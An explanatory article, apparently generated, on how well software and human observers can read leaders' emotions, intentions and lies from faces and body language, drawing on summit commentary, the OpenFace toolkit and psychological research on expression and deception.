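# How Reliably Machines Can Infer Leaders' Intentions from Faces and Body Language

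## What it would take to read an intention from a leader's face

A reading of a leader is a judgement about what a president, minister or central-bank governor feels or plans, based on their face, posture, gestures or gait. Intelligence services have studied film of foreign leaders since at least the Second World War, and newspapers publish their own readings after big summits. Software can now do part of this work by measuring a face or body in ordinary video, frame by frame, without a human coder. It is much harder to determine whether such measurements support a forecast of what the leader will do next.

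People made such readings by eye at the summit of 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, China, where Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met as a group for the first time, on the margins of an economic summit. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear security, United Nations reform and energy supplies, but reached no agreement to end Russia's war in Ukraine. Mollman (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin's body language reveals summit power plays*, collected the views of three specialists for Newsweek. Peter Collett, a psychologist formerly at Oxford, focused on the staging. Xi stood in the centre and the other two came to him, and Collett thought the person of lower status usually does more of the walking. Patti Wood, who writes books on body language, watched Trump at the table. She saw stooped shoulders, a gaze that wandered to the cameras and a voice that faded even as he praised his earlier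 meeting with Xi, and she concluded that he "looked done in". Abbie Maroño, a behavioural scientist, watched how the leaders touched each other. Putin held on to Trump's elbow, which she thought more assertive than Trump's quick taps on Putin's arm, though Trump later began to set the pace.

They differed most over Trump's greeting of Xi at the airport the day before, a handshake that Trump turned into a half-embrace. Wood called it "a power battle" and read Xi's pat on Trump's hand as a rebuke. Maroño found the embrace warm and friendly, with a slight element of dominance. Collett thought Trump touched and patted both men mainly to show friendship. Other observers also disagreed. In an AFP interview carried in Noovo Info's *Sommet entre Xi, Trump et Poutine* (2026), Gabor Holch, an intercultural management consultant in Shanghai, said Trump looked up from his notes, sought eye contact and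 behaved like a true statesman. In *Специалист по жестам оценил встречу трех лидеров в Китае*, the Russian state outlet Вести.ru reported profiler Ilya Stepanov's opinion that Trump was in the hardest position of the three.

Wood and Holch may both be right, about different minutes of film. Nobody can check their readings, because nobody recorded what the three men felt or had planned. A doctor's note might settle whether Trump was exhausted, but it is hard to say what would establish whether there was "a power battle."

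### From picture to forecast

Predicting a leader's actions from film takes four steps. An observer or a program measures a movement, infers an inner state from the movement, infers an intention from the state, and predicts an action from the intention. Each inference can be wrong even if the earlier steps were right.

Suppose a prime minister frowns during a televised meeting about a disputed border, and software correctly reports that her brows came down. An analyst infers anger, but she may have been straining to hear the interpreter. Even if she was angry, she may have been angry with her own defence minister, or with the neighbouring state but without any thought of attacking it. And even if she did intend to attack and had told her generals to prepare, she could call it off two weeks later because an ally objected, and the analyst's forecast would be wrong despite a correct reading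 of her movement, feeling and plan.

An example from Shenzhen shows the gap between the first two steps. Holch noticed that Putin took out his earpiece while he spoke, and explained that Putin wanted to concentrate completely on the text he was reading. The removal is visible in the film, but Holch's explanation is a guess. It is a sensible one, but Putin also didn't need an interpreter while he was speaking, and earpieces can be uncomfortable.

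Errors compound along the chain. Suppose the measurement is right nine times in ten, and the three later steps succeed seven, five and six times in ten, each given that the step before it was right. The whole chain then holds in 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 of cases, or about 19 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how little a better camera would help, since even perfect measurement would raise the total only to 21 per cent. A forecast can also come true when the chain is broken, because leaders attack for reasons that never showed on their faces, so one successful prediction is poor evidence that anyone read the leader's intention.

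A researcher can try to skip the middle steps and look for a direct statistical link between a leader's movements and later acts. This avoids having to name an emotion, which is useful because psychologists disagree so much about whether faces show emotions at all. However, finding such a link requires data on many leaders and many known outcomes, and the link has to hold for people and events outside that data.

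### How software measures a face

Software does best at the first step. OpenFace, a free toolkit that many researchers use, is a convenient example because its makers publish how it works. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that begins by finding the face in the frame and drawing a box around it. A neural network then places 68 or 98 landmarks, points that mark features such as the brows, eyelids, lips and jaw. For each landmark, it maps how probable each position is and computes the final position from that map. A second network, previously trained to recognise faces, turns the rest of the image into a list of numbers. The program joins the two descriptions and passes the result to three separate modules.

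One module scores action units, which are single visible muscle movements in the Facial Action Coding System, the standard way to describe a face without naming an emotion. Unit 12, for instance, is the pull at the corners of the lips in a smile. Another module estimates where each eye is pointing. The last, a classifier, gives the whole face one of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or contempt. Software that assigns such labels or scores to a person from face, voice or body is an emotion-recognition system. Programs for body pose work similarly. They locate the shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips and knees in each frame, join the points into a stick figure, and use it to calculate how far a person leans or how fast an arm moves.

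Training a network to recognize emotions in faces doesn't require a theory of emotion. People label a large set of pictures, and training adjusts the network until its answers resemble theirs. The OpenFace emotion module was trained on about a million images.

In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the toolkit's output gets worse as the task moves from measuring positions and angles to classifying expressions. The average landmark error is about 3 per cent of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. The gaze estimate is off by 2.6 degrees for people sitting at laptops, and by 10.6 degrees on a harder set in which people look in every direction. For action units, the toolkit reaches an F1 score of 59 to 62 per cent, depending on the version and the test set. F1 combines the share of real movements that the program finds with the share of its reports that are correct, so a program that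 finds 60 of 100 real frowns and also reports 40 false ones scores 60 per cent. The emotion module picks the right label for 60 per cent of pictures, compared with 65 per cent for the best specialised program tested and 12.5 per cent for guessing among eight equally common labels. Its accuracy stays near 59 per cent for faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera, which matters for summit footage because leaders often look at one another.

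In these tests, the program is right when it agrees with the label in the data set, and the label "anger" means that the face looked angry to whoever annotated it. The 60 per cent therefore measures how often the program agreed with the annotators about how a face looked, not how often the people in the pictures were angry. A program that matched every label would still have completed only the first of the four steps.

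### How to score a reading

For leaders, ground truth is independent knowledge of what the person felt, meant or did. It is harder to get for feelings and intentions, in the middle of the chain, than for movements and actions at either end. A trained coder can check a movement against the film. Checking a feeling takes at least an honest report from the person who had it. Intentions leave traces in orders, diaries and testimony, which governments may keep closed for decades. Most actions are easy to check because they happen in public.

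When ground truth is available, two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If leaders make 1,000 television appearances, and in 10 of them the speaker is secretly planning an attack, the base rate is 1 per cent. A test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent flags 8 of those 10. If its specificity is 90 per cent, it also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. An adviser would see only the 107 flags, and about one in thirteen of them would be correct.

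| | Attack planned | No attack planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the leader | 8 | 99 (false alarms) | 107 |
| Test does not flag the leader | 2 (false reassurances) | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The same test looks far better in a laboratory where half of the people are planning something, purely because the base rate is higher. Among 500 planners and 500 others, it would flag 400 planners and 50 others, so eight flags in nine would be right. Overall accuracy, by contrast, can understate the test's value. The test gives the correct answer on 89.9 per cent of the 1,000 appearances, while a rule of never flagging anyone would be correct on 99 per cent and miss every attack.

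People also differ in how they normally look and move, so a cue such as a slump or a frown has to be compared with the person's own baseline. Twenty-five blinks a minute would be a change for someone who usually blinks ten times, but not for someone who always blinks that often. Wood used an informal baseline in Shenzhen. She had seen Trump seem disengaged in meetings and then become animated when his turn came to speak, but this time he did not. Holch described Xi's signals as extremely subtle, a hint of a smile or of a frown. Software trained on a million other faces could easily miss that hint, or mistake his ordinary expression for a mood. Years of broadcasts could provide a baseline for most leaders, but only for how they perform in public, and they may behave quite differently in a room without cameras.

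### Who assesses leaders, and from what

Most official assessment of foreign leaders starts from material other than faces and body language. Dekleva, in *The Past, Present and Future of Leadership Analysis*, traces the practice to 1943, when the American wartime intelligence service asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a profile of Adolf Hitler. Langer's team interviewed defectors and former associates and read Hitler's speeches and writings. They also watched films of the speeches, as one source among many. Langer correctly named suicide as the most plausible end for Hitler. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1965, founded a unit there that similarly based its profiles on leaders' childhoods, careers, relationships and words. Its best-known profiles are those of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, which Jimmy Carter used at Camp David. Dekleva,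 who worked with Post, concedes that nobody has rigorously tested the method's outcomes.

The CIA also writes a "visit piece" for the president before a foreign leader arrives. A good one covers the leader's personality, his goals, the situation at home, the complaints he may raise and his prospects. Some of this concerns manner. Analysts described Samora Machel of Mozambique, for example, as "given to dominating conversation". *Intelligence Advantage*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared 34 declassified intelligence reports on African leaders, dating from 1961 to 1987, with 63 memos, public statements and press reports. It found successes and failures. The CIA correctly judged that Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire wanted to look independent while staying on good terms with Washington. But it kept naming Upper Volta as a likely topic for two West African leaders, and the subject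 appears nowhere in the surviving records of their talks. CSIS could grade these papers, at least roughly, because the analysts predicted what a visitor would want and raise, and records of the meetings exist. The Shenzhen readings contain little that anyone could grade in that way.

Language models are also being applied to this work. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from January of that year, reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot helps the agency profile leaders, a task for which it draws on intelligence from spies and public information. The report doesn't mention video or faces, and doesn't say how often a simulated leader answers as the real one would. *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI* (2026),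 by Giordano and Annett of the National Defense University, proposes building "cognitive digital twins" of whole leadership teams, which would give probabilities for how a team would respond to events. The proposed data include intelligence reports, foreign media and communications metadata, but not faces.

These methods infer a leader's intentions from words and past conduct, without using the face. They can fail in their own ways, but their success is not evidence that faces reveal intentions. Even if a simulated Putin answered every question as the real Putin would, we would still not know whether the real Putin's frown reveals anything about his intentions.

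### What states are known to do with leaders' faces

Very little is public about government efforts to read leaders' intentions from their bodies. The best documented is the Pentagon's Body Leads project, which studied the movements of Putin and other leaders. The clearest reports of a state applying AI to film of a foreign leader come from South Korea and concern health. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in October 2021 that the country's spy agency had used AI techniques and super-resolution video, among other methods, to judge that Kim Jong Un had lost about 44 pounds (20 kilograms) and remained healthy. In May 2023 a lawmaker put Kim's weight at more than 140 kilograms, citing AI analysis, according to The Jerusalem Post. Weight is much easier to infer than intention because it shows in the outline of the body, changes slowly, and could be checked on a scale. The same lawmaker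 also said Kim looked tired, with dark circles around his eyes, which is an inference about his state rather than a measurement of his body.

Claims about diplomacy are looser. In *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy*, the think tank fp21 says that computer vision can now detect microexpressions in video of negotiations. These are facial movements lasting a fraction of a second that some people believe reveal concealed emotion. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) lists analyzing raw video from United Nations Security Council debates among the things AI already does for diplomats. He doesn't specify in his summary whether the software examines the delegates' faces or only their words.

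The CIA's own journal has come closest to endorsing the idea, though for agents rather than leaders. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer writing in a personal capacity, suggests that case officers use AI to vet their agents. The article cites a system that used action units, gaze, head pose and microexpressions to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but Mulligan expects worse results in the field. Even if the system were 98 per cent accurate for both liars and honest people, testing 1,000 agents of whom 10 were lying would catch about 10 liars and wrongly accuse about 20 honest agents.

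Public reporting from 2025 and 2026 does not establish whether any government runs emotion-recognition software on foreign leaders, how well such a system performs, or whether a president has ever acted on its output. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence either way, because an agency would have reason to hide both a working system and a failed one. Mulligan lists "foreign leadership intentions" among the secrets that may remain obtainable only from human sources.

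## Laboratory studies of faces and emotions

Psychologists have studied the second step of the chain, from a facial movement to a feeling, for decades and still disagree about it. Most of their experiments cover six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Volunteers typically watch a film clip or look at a picture meant to provoke one of the six, then say how they felt. The researchers record the volunteers' faces and check whether the expected movements appeared.

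### Three theories of expression

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, proposed that a few basic emotions each have a characteristic facial expression that people share across cultures. In anger, for example, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten. Ekman allowed for some variation around each pattern. He thought that people learn display rules, social norms about when to hide or alter an expression, so a diplomat might smile at a colleague who had made him furious. Under this theory, an analyst can infer anger from a scowl after allowing for display rules.

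Alan Fridlund, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rejects the idea that faces express emotions. He treats a smile as a move in a social exchange that may make friendly contact more likely in a particular setting, whatever the person smiling feels. In a written debate over this view (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015, *Debate*), Fridlund said he knew of no scientific way to confirm that happiness is present or absent, so he could not accept that a face conveys it. The moderator, Andrea Scarantino, raised a difficulty that Dawkins and Krebs had found in animal communication. An animal that declares its intention early in a contest gives its opponent an advantage, and nothing prevents it from lying. A president negotiating over a border is in much the same position. If Fridlund is right, the president's face is a guide to how he wants viewers to respond, which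 may have little to do with what he plans.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks that people do express emotions with their faces, but in ways that vary with the person, the culture and the situation. Someone who is angry might scowl, widen their eyes or even laugh, depending on who else is in the room and what the angry person wants from them. The same person might scowl while concentrating. Ekman's followers accept that expressions vary like this, but they explain the variation as departures from a core pattern, caused by display rules or individual anatomy, whereas Barrett thinks it is how expression normally works.

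van Heijst and Kret (2025) argue that asking which camp is right holds research back, because the basic-emotion and constructionist theories deal with different questions about emotion. An analyst watching a leader can leave much of the dispute aside too. The practical issue is how often someone who infers a feeling from a face would be right, and experiments can put numbers on that.

### How often the expected face appears

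*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues (2019), is the most thorough review. It covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. It set four tests that a facial configuration should pass before anyone treats it as a sign of an emotion. People should usually make it when they have the emotion (reliability) and rarely make it otherwise (specificity). Both results should hold across studies, settings and populations (generalizability). There should also be good evidence, preferably not based on anyone's opinion, that the person really was in the emotional state (validity).

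Reliability corresponds to sensitivity, and Barrett and colleagues classed 70 to 90 per cent as strong, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. Spontaneous expressions of the six emotions had weak reliability in both laboratories and everyday settings, although people made the expected faces more often than chance would predict. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett put the rate of scowling in anger at about 25 per cent. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 per cent for adults in urban cultures. At either rate, an analyst who relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most cases.

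The review lists the specificity of spontaneous adult expressions as "unknown" because most researchers had not reported how often people make the face without having the emotion. Validity is also hard to establish, because nobody has found a bodily measure that identifies an emotion. Blood pressure, for instance, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Researchers therefore mostly compare faces with what people say they felt, but people can be mistaken about their feelings or unable to put them into words.

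Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of earlier experiments. The predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13 per cent of the time when they counted only complete expressions, coded with the Facial Action Coding System, and 23 per cent when they also accepted partial ones, such as lowered brows without tightened lips. The intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the facial expression had an average correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

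In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy interpreted the same numbers quite differently. They noted that the association is as much as one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the combined effects reported across personality and social psychology. This is good evidence that faces and feelings are related, but it is much less help to an analyst watching one leader on a screen, because a correlation of 0.30 means that differences in felt intensity account for only 9 per cent of the differences in facial intensity.

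Faces can be a poor guide to emotion even when the emotion is stronger than a laboratory film clip usually produces. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, in which the cheeks rise and the skin wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, and which many psychologists have taken as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, all while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether winners were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they felt. Fridlund would expect this, and it makes leaders' faces harder to read, because leaders have an audience whenever a camera is on them.

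### What else a scowl can mean

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues, 2021) used 604 published photographs of 155 professional actors. The photographer had given each actor a detailed scene to play, such as a biker who comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each scene evoked 13 emotions. Three trained coders recorded the action units in the photographs by eye, because software systematically miscoded some of the movements.

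For most emotions, the actors' poses only weakly resembled the predicted face, though the match was somewhat closer for fear, happiness and surprise. The actors scowled about 30 per cent of the time in scenes of anger, and about half of all the scowls in the collection went with other emotions.

An analyst needs the first rate to know how much anger goes unnoticed and the second to know how often a scowl misleads. The second also depends on how common anger is. The raters assigned 128 of the 604 scenes to anger, about one in five. If the actors scowled in 30 per cent of those, they made about 38 angry scowls. They scowled about as many times in the other 476 scenes, or in 8 per cent of them.

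Suppose that a minister scowls at the same rates but is angry in only 50 of her 1,000 public appearances. She scowls in 15 of those 50 and in 76 of the other 950, so an analyst who infers anger from every scowl is right about one time in six. The absence of a scowl is hardly more useful. She is angry in 35 of the 909 appearances without one, or just under 4 per cent, compared with her overall rate of 5 per cent, which the analyst could have assumed without watching.

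Strong emotion made the faces harder to interpret. When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the average share of matching faces that belonged to another emotion rose from 58 to 77 per cent across the nine emotions they could test. This may be because intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once, as a crisis may well do in a leader.

The team also tested how much a face contributes when people already know the situation. Some participants rated the faces alone, and others rated each face together with its scene. Ratings of the face and scene together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). Similarly, an analyst who knows that talks have just collapsed could easily see anger in the foreign minister's face largely because of that news, and so overestimate how much the footage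 reveals.

These results show how actors portrayed emotions, and nobody knows what the actors felt. They posed for still photographs, which don't capture the speed or order of movements, and they worked in an English-speaking, North American setting. The 8 per cent rate is therefore a rough guess at how often ordinary people scowl for other reasons, and a particular leader's rate could be much higher or lower.

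### The case for richer signals

Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works in Ekman's tradition, concedes part of the criticism. In a 2015 exchange with Fridlund, he and Daniel Cordaro put the correlation between felt emotion and the predicted facial movements at 0.25 to 0.40, which they called weak. They think researchers were mistaken to study the face by itself. Pride involves a smile, a head held back and an expanded posture. Embarrassed people control their smile, lower their head and look away. People can convey gratitude by touch, but apparently not by face or voice. Keltner and Cordaro expect the situation to matter less when observers have face, voice and body together, but they said experiments would have to settle how much.

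Alan Cowen, of the AI company Hume AI, has developed this reply with Keltner and others. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Cowen, Sauter and colleagues proposed replacing the six emotions and their stock faces with a far more detailed map. An abstract by Keltner, Brooks and Cowen on Hume AI's website describes more than 20 kinds of emotion, which blend into one another without sharp boundaries. This is a reasonable objection to much of the older research, since an experiment that tests only for a standard scowl will miss any other regular sign of anger. The more detailed map also gives up the simple matching of faces to emotions that made Ekman's theory attractive to security agencies. If a prime minister's expression blends several of 20 emotions, an analyst needs much more data to identify it.

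How much these richer signals help with leaders depends on what the researchers measured. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that psychologists have confused how feelings show in the face, how accurately observers judge those feelings, and how observers respond to the look of a face regardless of what the person feels. Posed photographs can be used to study only the last of these, because the person posing does not feel the emotion shown. Two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used just four collections of mostly posed pictures. When observers agree that such a picture shows anger, they agree only about what anger looks like, and the same is true of the annotators who label images for software.

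In their best-known cross-cultural work, Cowen's team applied machine learning to real-world behaviour to test whether particular facial expressions go with social occasions such as weddings and sporting competitions (abstract excerpted in Bownds, 2020). Such links are evidence that expression is not random. They do not show what a particular wedding guest felt, because many guests smile out of politeness, and the work did not address reported feelings or observers' accuracy. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an analyst needs because it covers experience as well as expression, in North America, Europe and Japan.

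The most encouraging figures on felt emotion come from tennis. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) compares each player's feelings and expressions across points in competitive matches. Players tended to show more emotion after points they felt more strongly about, with correlations of 0.58 for won points and 0.64 for lost ones, about twice the average that Durán and Fernández-Dols found. After a won point, each extra unit of felt intensity also nearly doubled the odds that outside coders saw a positive expression.

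The result supports using a personal baseline for leaders. However, anyone who knew the score could already guess whether the player felt good or bad, and the expression mainly showed how strongly. Tennis players also have less reason to hide pleasure at winning a point than a minister has to hide pleasure at an opponent's concession.

### Culture

Ekman's claim that expressions are universal rests partly on photographs he took of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in the 1960s. He used his knowledge of each situation to match the faces to emotions, and concluded that they fitted his scheme. Barrett and colleagues report that when other researchers showed the pictures to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders chose Ekman's labels no more often than chance. Trobrianders also read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat. An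 analyst who relied on the Western reading could mistake a threatening leader for a frightened one.

Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Most cross-cultural evidence on how people produce expressions comes from poses or imagined situations. *The expression of awe* (2026), a paper by proponents of basic-emotion theory, describes an experiment in which students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States imagined 22 situations and expressed themselves freely. For awe, they imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall. Raised eyebrows, a smile, an open mouth and a backward movement of the head were common in all five countries, and participants shared 63 per cent of the elements of the expression.

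The same experiment also found 104 cultural "accents" on top of the shared movements, according to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026). Chinese students, for example, lowered their heads more often for negative emotions. Another experiment suggests that posed faces may reveal little about ordinary behaviour. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), by Sato and colleagues, found that participants could copy the standard faces well from photographs. When they responded to emotional scenarios, though, only happiness and surprise clearly produced the predicted expressions.

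These are group averages and should not be used as rules for reading individuals. According to the 2026 review, people in collectivist cultures tend to be more inhibited in expressing emotions. But decades in party politics or a reserved temperament would explain Xi Jinping's faint smiles and frowns in Shenzhen just as well as culture would.

### From volunteers to leaders

Most of the differences between a head of government at a summit and a student in a laboratory make the leader's face harder to read. The first difference is that leaders have more practice at controlling their expressions. Most people's expressions combine voluntary and involuntary control, which use different nerve pathways. Dawel and colleagues cite patients with neurological damage who can pose a smile on request but don't smile at something pleasant, and others with the opposite problem. A leader who has posed for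 cameras for 30 years can presumably produce a convincing smile when needed. The nearest evidence is an experiment described in a review, *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression* (2026), in which actors posed all six standard emotions more intensely than non-actors did. Research on lying addresses the separate question of whether a suppressed feeling still shows in very brief movements.

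Leaders also face several audiences at once. Trump's half-embrace of Xi was visible to Xi, both delegations, American voters and Putin, and he may have meant it for any of them. An experiment could vary the audience and measure how facial expressions change, and the judo studies suggest they would change a lot. Researchers could also compare public footage of one president delivering the same message at home and abroad, which would show how he adapts to each audience but not what he felt.

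When leaders talk through an interpreter, an analyst could easily match a frown to the wrong remark. A leader who doesn't speak the other's language reacts when the translation arrives, perhaps several seconds after the original words, and by then the speaker may have moved on. Researchers could study this with volunteers who negotiate through an interpreter and report their feelings after each exchange, though the volunteers would have far less at stake than a government does. None of the experiments described here did so.

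The existing studies justify scepticism about general rules. If a scowl is a poor sign of anger in volunteers with little reason to hide it, it is unlikely to be a good one in a leader with many reasons to do so. But the studies cannot rule out that a particular leader is unusually easy to read and, for example, always tightens his lips when he is angry. To establish that, researchers would need his candid account of how he felt on many occasions, including those when his lips stayed still, and he has little reason to give it to a foreign government.

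## Laboratory studies of lies and intended acts

Psychologists can study lies with more certainty than feelings because they can decide who lies. In the standard experiment, they film volunteers, usually students, who have been told to lie or tell the truth about something such as an opinion or a staged theft. Other volunteers then watch the film and judge who is lying, or trained coders count smiles, glances and hand movements so that the researchers can compare liars with truth-tellers. Either way, the researchers know whether each statement was a lie, which they almost never know about a statement by a head of government.

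### Why a lie might show

Paul Ekman, the main proponent of universal expressions, also gave the best-known reason to expect that lies are visible. According to Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), he and Wallace Friesen argued in 1969 that a liar with a lot at stake has to hide both the feelings that the lie conceals and the guilt, anxiety or shame of lying, and that some of this emotion shows in movement. They expected the legs and feet to reveal the most and the face the least, because people have more practice and more reason to control their faces. If they were right, film of leaders is poorly suited to detecting lies, since cameras focus on the face and a lectern or table often hides the legs.

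Vrij, Hartwig and Granhag, in *Reading Lies*, object that the theory doesn't specify which emotions liars should feel or when, or explain why an honest person under suspicion wouldn't feel the same ones. Some of the rival theories they review treat lying as hard mental work, because a liar has to invent plausible details that nobody can contradict. In her own theory, DePaulo stresses that liars and truth-tellers both want to look honest and go about it in similar ways, which would leave few visible differences between them.

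Bond and DePaulo add that people imagine liars as tormented but are lenient about their own lies, because they usually think they have good reasons for them. A president who denies a planned raid in order to protect the soldiers may feel no guilt.

### What coders and observers detect

In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues published the largest review of how liars behave, covering 158 possible cues. Vrij and colleagues focus on the 50 cues examined in at least six studies. Of these, 35 were at least partly nonverbal, and 26 of those 35 had no relationship with lying. Gaze aversion, which people around the world most often name as a sign of lying, was among those 26. Fidgeting also had no systematic link with lying.

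The cues that worked were mostly weak. Researchers measure a cue's strength with d, the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller, measured in standard deviations. The nine working cues with a nonverbal element had an average d of 0.25. Facial pleasantness had a d of 0.12, and a nervous appearance 0.27. The strongest cue, at 0.55, was how direct and involved the speaker's words and voice sounded. Liars' pupils were also more dilated, but pupils respond to light too, and television footage rarely shows them clearly.

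If liars and truth-tellers are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an observer who used the best possible cut-off on a cue with a d of 0.25 would be right 55 per cent of the time. Facial pleasantness alone would give 52 per cent, and the strongest cue 61 per cent. *Lessons From Pinocchio* concluded from simulations that publication bias and small studies may have greatly inflated many of the published effects, so these percentages may be too high.

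Human judges are about as accurate as the weak cues would suggest. Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged lies and truths without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. They identified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, so they tended to believe what people told them. Police officers and other supposed experts were no more accurate than students, though Vrij and colleagues note that experts are more confident.

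If 50 of a minister's 1,000 public statements were lies, judges with these rates would identify about 24 of them and wrongly call 370 true statements lies. Only 6 per cent of their accusations would be right, compared with 5 per cent if they picked statements at random.

Watching the speaker doesn't seem to help much. Vrij and colleagues report from the same review that accuracy was 52 per cent for people who could only see the speaker, 63 per cent for those who could only hear the speaker, and 56 per cent for those who could do both. The experiments differed in other ways, so seeing the speaker may not have caused the whole drop from 63 to 56 per cent, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy.

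People who see only the picture are also more inclined to call the speaker a liar, perhaps because they must rely mostly on stereotypes about shifty behaviour. Vrij and colleagues suggest that this explains why American investigators, who are trained to attend to behaviour, typically suspect too many people of lying, while British investigators, who are trained to ignore it, do not. An intelligence service that taught its analysts to watch for behavioural cues might therefore get more false alarms without catching many more lies.

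The judges in most of these experiments saw a stranger briefly and had no independent evidence. An analyst who has followed a president for ten years and has satellite photographs of his army will surely catch some lies that those judges would miss. But a photograph of tanks at the border exposes a false denial regardless of the president's facial expression.

### Wrong cues, or too little to see

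Judges may perform this poorly because they rely on the wrong cues, a mistake that training could correct, or because the cues they use are roughly right but too weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011) tried to separate these two explanations in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

They used a method called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for judgements based on uncertain signs. It gives every cue two correlations, one with actual lying and the other with observers' belief that someone is lying. For example, liars give fewer details (a correlation of −0.20), and observers suspect people who give few details (−0.37), so observers are right to use this cue, though it is a weak one. In simplified form, the model is a product:

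accuracy ≈ how well the cues predict lying × how closely the judge's use of the cues matches their real value × how consistently the judge uses them.

In an invented example where the three factors are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, accuracy, expressed as a correlation, is about 0.22. Teaching the judge to weigh every cue perfectly would raise the middle factor to 1 but increase accuracy only to 0.24. Doubling the strength of the cues would double accuracy to about 0.43.

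Hartwig and Bond found that real judgements are close to this example. Across studies, the cues that made people look deceptive were largely those that went with actual deception, with a correlation of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. The match was very strong when they combined the cues. People rarely used the wrong cues, and their main problem was that liars showed little sign of lying.

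People are also poor at describing how they judge whether someone is lying. In a survey of 58 countries, gaze aversion was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51. Yet in experiments, eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judgements of lying. People relied much more on whether the speaker seemed ambivalent or incompetent. An analyst who explains a reading by writing "he wouldn't meet her eye" may therefore have been persuaded by something else, which makes such explanations hard to review.

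Training should then produce modest gains, and researchers have found roughly that. Vrij and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in which training on visual and vocal cues brought small improvements and training on the content of speech brought medium ones. Matsumoto (2012) reports more favourably that training in verbal and nonverbal cues together made people significantly more accurate on both lies and truths. However, they improved on videos of mock crimes and not on videos of opinions, and a leader's statement about policy is often closer to an opinion.

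### The case for combining cues

Cues that are weak on their own, such as vague speech, a higher voice and a tense face, might identify liars better when combined. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tested this with 144 groups of liars and truth-tellers, who produced 26,866 messages. They included only studies in which researchers had chosen the cues in advance, and excluded software that learns its own rules for detecting lies.

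The combined cues correlated at 0.52 with lying. This figure is too optimistic, because each equation was fitted to people whose lies the researchers already knew about, and some of the fit was luck. Hartwig and Bond used a formula to correct for this and estimated a correlation of 0.42 for new statements, equivalent to about 68 per cent accuracy. This is clearly better than the 54 per cent that human judges achieve, but it is a calculated estimate, not the result of a test on new liars.

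Only 20 per cent of the cues in an average sample were visible. Nearly half came from the content of speech, and the rest were written cues, vocal cues and general impressions. Yet both sides in the debate about body language have since described the 68 per cent as a result about nonverbal cues. Vrij and colleagues cite it as evidence that even an ideal observer of behaviour does rather badly, while defenders of nonverbal cues use it to argue that clusters of behaviour work. The mix of cues made no significant difference to accuracy, so visible cues may be as good as the others. But the experiments varied so much that this comparison could easily have missed a difference. We can therefore infer little from the 68 per cent about what an analyst could learn from silent film.

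Fitting an equation of this kind also requires many statements made in similar circumstances, each known to be a lie or the truth. Researchers can arrange this with students. For a single prime minister, they would need dozens each of proven lies and proven truths from comparable occasions, and exposed lies may differ from undetected ones.

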